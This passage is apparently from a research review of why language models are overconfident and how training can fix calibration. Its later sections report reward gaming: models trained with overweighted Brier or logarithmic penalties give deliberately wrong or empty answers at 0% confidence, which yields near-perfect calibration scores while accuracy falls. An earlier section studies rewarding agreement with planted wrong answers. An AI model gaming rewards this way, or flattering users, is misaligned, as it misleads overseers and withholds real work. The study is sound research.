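It is less clear that this bias came from human raters. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence ratings, so few raters can have chosen between an answer with a confidence rating of 9 and one with a 2. A reward model might treat the rating more like a mark out of ten for quality. Some of the questions, such as how to detail a car, also have no single right answer. Whatever its origin, the bias rewards an assistant for stating high confidence if the reward model's input includes the assistant's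 ratings.

The researchers tried two corrections that don't require knowing which answers are correct. One, called PPO-M, further trains the reward model on pairs containing the same answer with a high and a low confidence rating. The model is trained to score the high-confidence version higher if raters had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence version higher if they had rejected it. After this training, one reward model favoured the high rating on 38% of rejected answers, down from 94%.

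The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If *r* is the answer's score, *a* the average and *s* the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the assistant's reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 with a stated confidence of 90%, but only 1.2 with 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 with 90% and 0.8 with 20%. High confidence therefore earns more than low confidence on answers that score above average, and less on the rest.

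This is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in *s*, so if an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, stating 100% confidence maximizes the expected reward. The reward also depends on how an answer compares with other answers rather than with the truth, so even if every answer were right, the below-average ones would earn more with low confidence.

Even so, both corrections helped. Leng and colleagues trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on six sets of questions. The table gives the ECE of Llama's stated confidence when it reasoned before answering. For the column headed "Ratings shown", some of the training prompts asked for confidence ratings, but the reward model was uncorrected.

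| Questions | Before preference training | Standard training | Ratings shown | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Science exams | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Counting objects | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
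| Professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. When the tests without reasoning are included, the training lowered Llama's expected calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. It raised Mistral's in 8 of 12, but never by more than 0.02. Some of Llama's improvement came from higher accuracy. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while its stated confidence was close to the maximum before and after training.

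The better evidence for reward-model bias is the comparison between "Ratings shown" and PPO-M, which used the same training prompts and differed only in the reward model. PPO-M had the lower ECE in all 24 comparisons across the two models. On professional knowledge, Llama's average stated confidence was about 89% after standard training and 98% when the ratings were included in what the uncorrected reward model scored. These averages were calculated by adding ECE to accuracy, which works if the model is overconfident throughout. Standard training did less harm, probably because its prompts didn't ask for ratings, so there was little for the bias to affect.

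Both corrections kept accuracy and conversational quality close to those of standard training, but they improved discrimination only slightly. On school mathematics, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C, still little better than chance. Like Stone and Opel's art students, the model had mostly learned to lower its confidence on all its answers. A version for DPO did better, raising Mistral's AUROC on the same questions from 0.53 to 0.72.

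### Collapse onto one answer

Xiao and colleagues studied answer probabilities instead of stated confidence. They attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours one answer more strongly than raters did. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

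Their four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 after preference training. These figures don't show how common poor calibration is, because the researchers deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. They didn't use the official version of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it was already decently calibrated.

To repair the models, they trained them further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters, using the same logarithmic penalty that base models learn from. They compared this with temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by a single adjustable factor and leaves its choice of answer unchanged. The ECE on 2,000 new questions from the same sources was:

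| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. The models seem to have kept most of their gains from preference training. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the unrepaired versions, the repaired models won 46% to 62% of the time.

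A more intensive version of the repair, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.09. Xiao and colleagues explain this result with a theory that each type of model has a maximum accuracy compatible with perfect calibration, above which some miscalibration is unavoidable. They don't know where that limit lies for real models, so they can't yet use the theory to predict when a repair will fail.

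The success of temperature scaling fits the idea of collapse, because softening every probability by the same factor should help if training has made them all too sharp. A preference for confident wording is a less natural explanation, since the models answered with a single letter. But the success of fine-tuning is weak evidence about the original cause, because training on correct answers with a proper scoring rule should improve calibration whatever had damaged it.

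### Rewarding agreement with users

Raters may also like answers that agree with them, which can make models sycophantic. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding agreement harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on prompts containing a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for words that expressed certainty. Sahoo trained a control model on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

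On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model rewarded for agreement. The increase of 0.006 over the starting model was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), so the "collapse" in the title did not happen in this experiment. After Sahoo recalibrated all three models with the same method, the one rewarded for agreement had a lower ECE than the starting model (0.042 against 0.060).

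The result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless either. The training was short, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts sampled beforehand, so it may have resisted the training. Sahoo also rewarded agreeable and confident wording but measured the probabilities of answer letters on ordinary exam questions. A model could learn to flatter users without changing those probabilities much. Agreement can even make a model less assertive, if it gives way when a user objects to a correct answer.

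### An experiment to separate the two causes

Neither Leng and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues separate the raters' preference for confident answers from the optimiser's tendency to concentrate probability. Leng and colleagues changed how the reward model treats confidence, but measured only the assistant's stated confidence. Xiao and colleagues measured answer probabilities, but didn't vary the preference for confidence. Sahoo's reward favoured both agreement and confident wording, so even a clear effect would have been hard to attribute to either one. Training on correctness rewards sharpens answer probabilities without any raters, so concentration can happen on its own, but this doesn't show how much of it happens in preference training.

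A cleaner experiment would start with one model and one set of answer pairs, and vary only how often raters prefer confident wording. Some pairs would contain the same answer in a confident and a cautious version. Raters would choose the confident version 60% of the time in one set of training data, 50% in a second, and 40% in a third. Their choices between answers with different content would be the same in all three. Researchers would then train two copies of the model on each set, one with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model and one with a weak penalty, and measure stated confidence and answer probability on questions with known answers.

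If raters' taste drives stated confidence, that confidence should rise in the first set, stay about the same in the second and fall in the third. If the optimiser drives answer probabilities, they should become too extreme in all three sets, and more so with the weaker penalty. The two causes could interact, since a weaker penalty would amplify the effect of any such taste.

Researchers would also need to test whether real raters prefer confident answers, by showing them the same answers in different wordings. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest testing "I am not sure" and "a 57% chance" as separate versions, and those of Sah and colleagues suggest letting only some of the raters check the facts. If raters had no preference for confidence, collecting better ratings would improve calibration little, and developers would do better to strengthen the penalty or recalibrate the model after training.

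## The view that models register uncertainty but report it badly

Recalibration can bring a model's average confidence into line with its accuracy, but it can't show which answers to distrust unless something in the model already separates right answers from wrong ones. The last of the four explanations holds that judges, both human and machine, often have useful information about their likely errors but do a poor job of turning it into a number.

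### From a feeling of doubt to a number

Koriat and colleagues described confidence as a two-step process in which a person first feels some doubt about an answer and then translates that feeling into a number such as 80%. In typical experiments, people were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, about 75% of the time when they said 90%, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain. Their numbers were too high but rose with their accuracy, so the feeling of doubt carried some information. Anyone who knew these figures could correct for the overconfidence by reading "90%" as 75%.

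If people register their uncertainty but translate it badly into reported confidence, that would explain why a single round of feedback produced most of the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training course. But better translation should also have helped on tasks that used the same response format with different content, and the improvement did not carry over to those tasks.

The reasons people wrote for and against each answer suggest that the first step is also at fault. Participants rated the strength of each reason, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the answer they chose and 0.37 with that of the reasons against the answer they rejected. For reasons that contradicted their choice, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.03. People had just written these reasons on the same page, yet the reasons had no bearing on how sure they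 were of one answer compared with another. Better translation of doubt into numbers could lower their stated confidence overall, but it couldn't make that confidence reflect evidence that never affected how doubtful they felt.

### Signals inside the model

To look for a hidden signal of uncertainty in a language model, researchers train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the language model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate over 50 attempts at each question, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe, which predicted the confidence the model would state, relied on an almost unrelated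 pattern of activity.

The researchers could also change stated confidence directly. Adding the confidence pattern to Mistral-7B's activity raised its average confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Stated confidence can track accuracy even if the two correspond to unrelated patterns inside the model, because those patterns can still tend to occur together. A better test is to compare how well probes and stated confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning, so stated confidence left out usable information.

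*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a different fault in a model built for forecasting. A probe of the model and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 and that of stated confidence was 0.093. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. Stated confidence ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did but was too high, much like that of Koriat's participants. The ECE comparison also favours the probe, because researchers fit probes to known outcomes and usually leave stated confidence unadjusted. Recalibrating stated confidence on the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap.

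A model's internal signal of uncertainty is sometimes weak. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistant models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Google's larger Gemma 3 27B, a probe of the activity just before the answer reached an AUROC of only 0.59, so even a perfect report of that signal would help users little.

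### A report of something else

Stated confidence might also be a fairly accurate report of a model's commitment to its answer rather than of the answer's chance of being correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence stated on a ten-step scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For answer probability, the median difference was only 0.02.

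Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer. If so, rescaling the number won't turn it into a good estimate of correctness, and developers would do better to use another signal. But confidence and commitment can't be very closely linked in every model, since the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer questions despite stating high confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) proposes another reading, in which stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looks plausible. Probes in that study could detect reasoning based on corrupted input when stated confidence did not reflect the problem.

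### Confidence in one's own answers

Assistants receive conversations in a fixed chat format that marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Most studies test assistants only in this format, so their results don't show whether poor calibration comes from the training or the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by testing six open models in three conditions: the base model with a plain text prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with the question in the chat format.

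The average ECE on the MMLU multiple-choice exam was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with the plain prompt, and 0.22 with the chat format. About five sixths of the increase therefore came from training, although the comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

The researchers then tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They put each of the four options, in turn, either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. These are the average increases when the answer was in the assistant's part:

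| How the model gave its confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.26 |

The researchers supplied every option, so three quarters of the answers labelled as the assistant's were wrong, and the assistant had not produced any of them. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's part of the conversation, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's part. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where confidence rose by 8 to 22 points.

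Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they were labelled as the user's and up to 60% when they were labelled as the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that they must have been confident in it. Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The result directly supports the view that the fault is in the reporting, because the model could recognise an answer as wrong under one label but failed to report this under the other.

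The finding suggests pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence, which improved calibration without retraining. It is less clear how much this helps to pick out wrong answers. The study measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, and models this overconfident would have improved on both scores just by lowering their confidence on every answer.

### An answer word that copies its reasoning

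Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) report that the probability of the final answer word is then a poor guide to whether the answer is true. They trained three small Qwen3 models on 500 examples at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or correctness rewards, and took the probability of the answer word as the model's confidence. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the largest, 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the researchers' proposed correction.

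| Test | Before training | SFT | Correctness rewards | Rewards with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 81%, 0.17 | 81%, 0.06 | 84%, 0.15 | 82%, 0.11 |
| Similar questions, new source | 92%, 0.07 | 92%, 0.04 | 94%, 0.05 | 96%, 0.02 |
| Content moderation | 82%, 0.17 | 88%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.11 | 88%, 0.07 |
| Moderation, new source | 84%, 0.15 | 87%, 0.07 | 86%, 0.14 | 89%, 0.06 |

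Models trained with correctness rewards were usually more accurate than SFT models but less well calibrated. However, the reward-trained models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models learned to answer directly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of reasoning first.

In a further experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question in the same dataset, chosen because it led to a different answer. The model switched to the inserted reasoning's answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave the new answer word a probability close to 100%. This suggests that the answer word copies the conclusion of the reasoning, and that its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, even when the reasoning is about another question.

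The model's uncertainty can still affect which chain of reasoning it writes. Suppose 60% of its attempts at a question end in A and 40% end in B, and each attempt gives its own conclusion a probability of 100%. The overall probability of A is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

but no single attempt shows this. A user would have to run the model several times and see how often the answers agree.

Copying also limits what training can do. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of a model's own attempts over others, and the untrained models made almost no cautious attempts. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each question from these models, the answer word had a probability above 99% in at least 94.6% of the answers.

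The proposed correction therefore acts only on the answer word. Training pushes the probability of a right answer toward 100%, but when the answer is wrong, it pushes all the options toward equal probability. Pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower would make the model give a different answer from the one its reasoning supports. The correction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 comparisons with ordinary correctness rewards, with little or no loss of accuracy.

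However, it leaves some overconfidence by design. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 90% of the time, the average target for the answer word is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. At 60% accuracy, it is 80%.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model's earlier words may be a better guide to its confidence than its final word. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One copy imitated correct solutions from a stronger model (SFT), another was rewarded for correct answers, and the third wrote its own solutions while the stronger model supplied target probabilities for each next token (distillation). They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were, so their results concern ranking more than calibration.

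Researchers tested whether a model's confidence before it began reasoning distinguished the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. After the model had reasoned, they compared a majority vote among its complete solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote, accuracy | Vote among most confident 10%, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
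| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Correctness rewards | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Distillation gave the most useful confidence before reasoning, and rewarding correct answers gave the most useful confidence afterwards. The researchers credit supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the best signal during reasoning for abandoning bad attempts early. Stopping low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the computing budget remained raised the SFT model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%. SFT's lead is modest, since the distilled model rose from 20.8% to 26.5% on the same test and gained more than the SFT model on an easier one.

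Some of these differences arise from where the signal appears in the reasoning. In the model trained on correctness rewards, right and wrong solutions had similar confidence at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, confidence was informative early on, but wrong solutions later had higher confidence than right ones. Using only the last 40% of each solution raised the accuracy of the rewarded model's confidence-based vote to about 63%. The researchers chose these intervals using the 2024 AIME, which was also one of their four tests.

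An AUROC of 0.32 is also more informative than it looks, because it means the model was usually more confident on the problems it would fail. Reversing the confidence ranking would give 0.68, better than the distilled model's 0.64. But a user would need problems with known answers to find out whether to reverse it.

The relationship between answer probability and correctness can reverse within a single model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B, which uses the same weights in both modes. High answer probability indicated a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. Althoubi also tested 280 combinations of model, question set and confidence-weighted voting method, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Li and colleagues' gain from correctness rewards may therefore be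 hard to repeat on other models.

### Habitual confidence figures

When reasoning models state their confidence, they mostly use a few high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question from three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the numbers clustered at the top of the scale for wrong answers too.

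The habit largely persists when developers reward honest confidence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen numbers that the model sometimes states. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other one. Under the Brier score, 40% is the better statement by 0.3025 on average. The push toward it is proportional to the product of the two frequencies and this advantage, so, as with sharpening, it is weak when one choice dominates:

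0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3025 = 0.003.

If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. With eight attempts per question, which is typical in this kind of training, the model would state 40% at least once on only about 8% of such questions.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty. The ECE fell during training, but discrimination on the training questions did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

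Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each question 50 times and replace the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model succeeds 30 times out of 50, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as the success rate.

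The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the examples but imitates the reasoning only in those with right answers. These were the average results on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds:

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
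|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Calibration reward alone | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also lowered the average ECE and raised the AUROC when the researchers combined it with four other reinforcement learning methods. The habit evidently doesn't prevent all improvement without CalibSFT, since the calibration reward alone raised the AUROC on the mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82. The improvement on new mathematics questions suggests that the model had some usable information about its own errors but rarely expressed it. But CalibSFT also taught the model how often it succeeds at mathematics, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better reporting of information the model already had.

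### Errors that the model repeats

The view that models register uncertainty but report it badly explains why simple corrections often work. If a model already ranks its answers reasonably well, changing the scale or the wording of the question may be enough to improve its reported confidence. But a lower expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence for this view on its own, because lowering every confidence score can also reduce ECE.

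The hardest cases are errors a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong and separated the errors that all 15 repeated from the rest. They then tested how well different signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

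| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe of the model's own activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers selected them for perfect agreement. The drop in the other signals is more informative. Probes still did much better than chance, so these errors do leave some trace in the model. But the probes may partly have detected the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong. When the researchers trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the probes' AUROC on repeated errors was 0.69 to 0.79.

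This problem may become relatively more important as models become more accurate. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reasoning has a similar effect: it made errors rarer, but those that remained were harder to catch by asking again. Althoubi found that when Qwen3-32B gave two wrong answers to the same competition mathematics problem, they matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five sets of questions.

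A second model can help detect repeated errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept repeating a mistake. In one test, a probe of a larger model's activity as it read a smaller model's answers, used alone, detected repeated errors better than a probe of the smaller model (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.83). Some of the evidence for doubting an answer therefore has to come from outside the model that gave it.

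## Whether rewarding honest confidence works without losing accuracy

The most direct test of the scoring explanation is to change only a model's reward, keeping the same questions and the same checking of answers. If bad scoring causes overconfidence, a reward that depends on stated confidence should restore calibration. If the simple feedback view is right, calibration should not improve, since the outcomes are the same. Under the amended version of that view, in which outcomes must be compared with the model's confidence, we should see the same improvement as under the scoring explanation, so this test can't distinguish the two.

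The other views make different predictions. If audiences cause the overconfidence, a model without preference training shouldn't be overconfident under either reward. If the problem is in how the model reports its confidence, the new reward should help most where the model already has a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

Researchers mostly agree that such rewards improve calibration. They disagree about whether the improvement costs accuracy.

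### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, answer it, discuss what might be wrong with the answer, and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*x* − (*q* − *x*)².

With a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With 10%, they earn 0.19 and −0.01.

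An obvious worry is that the model might choose an answer it knows to be wrong, because it can then be perfectly calibrated by stating 0%. The algebra rules this out. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Honest confidence makes the last term zero. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0.

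Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained other copies on 15,000 math problems. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to undo honest scoring. In the table, the combined reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty.

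| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.9 points, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. After training on correctness alone, the model stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every HotpotQA question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because it got more answers right.

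Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the model's discussion of its possible errors. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model for the same discussion, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on the combined reward to skip the discussion, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

This shows that scoring can fix overconfidence, but not that bad scoring caused it. The base model was overconfident by about 50 points on HotpotQA before it received any reward. It had no preference training either, so raters' choices can't be the direct cause.

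Results on HotpotQA give some support to the reporting view. The correctness-trained model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, although its stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. The model therefore already had a useful signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On mathematics, the answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, so any hidden signal must have been elsewhere. A second model, trained to predict whether the first model's mathematics answers were right, reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the combined reward. Developers who can run two models could therefore get good confidence estimates without changing the first.

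Results were similar for two other models on HotpotQA. The combined reward lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Compared with the correctness reward, accuracy was 0.4 points lower for OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 points lower for Qwen3-8B.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The method depends on rewarding correctness as well as calibration. An earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt*, uses a logarithmic score for stated confidence and no reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier penalty and used this version to further train a model they had already trained for correctness. When the penalty applied to everything the model wrote, accuracy fell to 0%. The model was still perfectly calibrated, because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

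When the penalty applied only to the discussion and the stated confidence, as work on *Rewarding Doubt* had suggested, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The ECE was a respectable 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

Including a reward for correctness isn't enough if the penalty is too large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, multiply the Brier penalty by a weight *k*. A model that does its best and states its confidence honestly then earns, on average,

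*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.09 for *k* = 1 but −0.12 for *k* = 2. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so with *k* = 2 the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. This is true whenever its chance of being right, *p*, is below 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% for *k* = 2. If the reward instead adds a full-weight logarithmic score to correctness, the threshold is about 65%.

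Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on four sets of questions. The figures are accuracy on new questions. The last column is for a version of HotpotQA from which they removed paragraphs, much as Damani and colleagues had done.

| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
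| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic score | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The collapses came where the model was usually wrong, as expected from the arithmetic. In the last column, the double penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on questions that included both needed paragraphs and by 54% on questions that included neither. A developer could easily miss that the model was giving up selectively if overall accuracy still rose during training.

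Calibration measures make the problem harder to spot, because they improve when a model gives deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Such answers are very easy to tell apart from right ones. The model that got 9.5% of its answers right had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 under the ordinary Brier penalty.

Some of this giving up is reasonable, since "Unknown" may be the best reply to a question whose evidence is missing. On the HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, the larger Qwen3-4B declined to answer 13% of the time before training. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 3%, while training with the ordinary Brier penalty left it at 13%. The double penalty raised it to 29%, and accuracy fell from 44% to 37%.

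Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. Damani and colleagues built an artificial task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. When trained with a logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, training with the logarithmic score gave 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier penalty. Reinforcement learning can reinforce giving up only if the model sometimes tries it, so chance and the model's starting habits probably affect whether it learns to do so.

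### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues prove which rewards remove the incentive to give up. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence must be the best policy, which requires

*c* *f*′(*c*) + (1 − *c*) *g*′(*c*) = 0,

so that when the true chance is *c*, a small change in stated confidence gains nothing on average. Raising the confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one. Finally, at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

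The last condition matters because an honest model's expected reward changes at a rate of *f* − *g* as its chance of being right increases. Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases, the difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. If the difference isn't negative there, an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward.

With the Brier penalty, a right answer given with 0% confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so a wrong answer can earn more if *k* is greater than 1. With a logarithmic score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. Developers can still use a logarithmic score if they set a minimum confidence and give the score a small weight. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.3% on DeepMath with a weight of about 0.19, whereas its score had fallen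 to zero with the full weight.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

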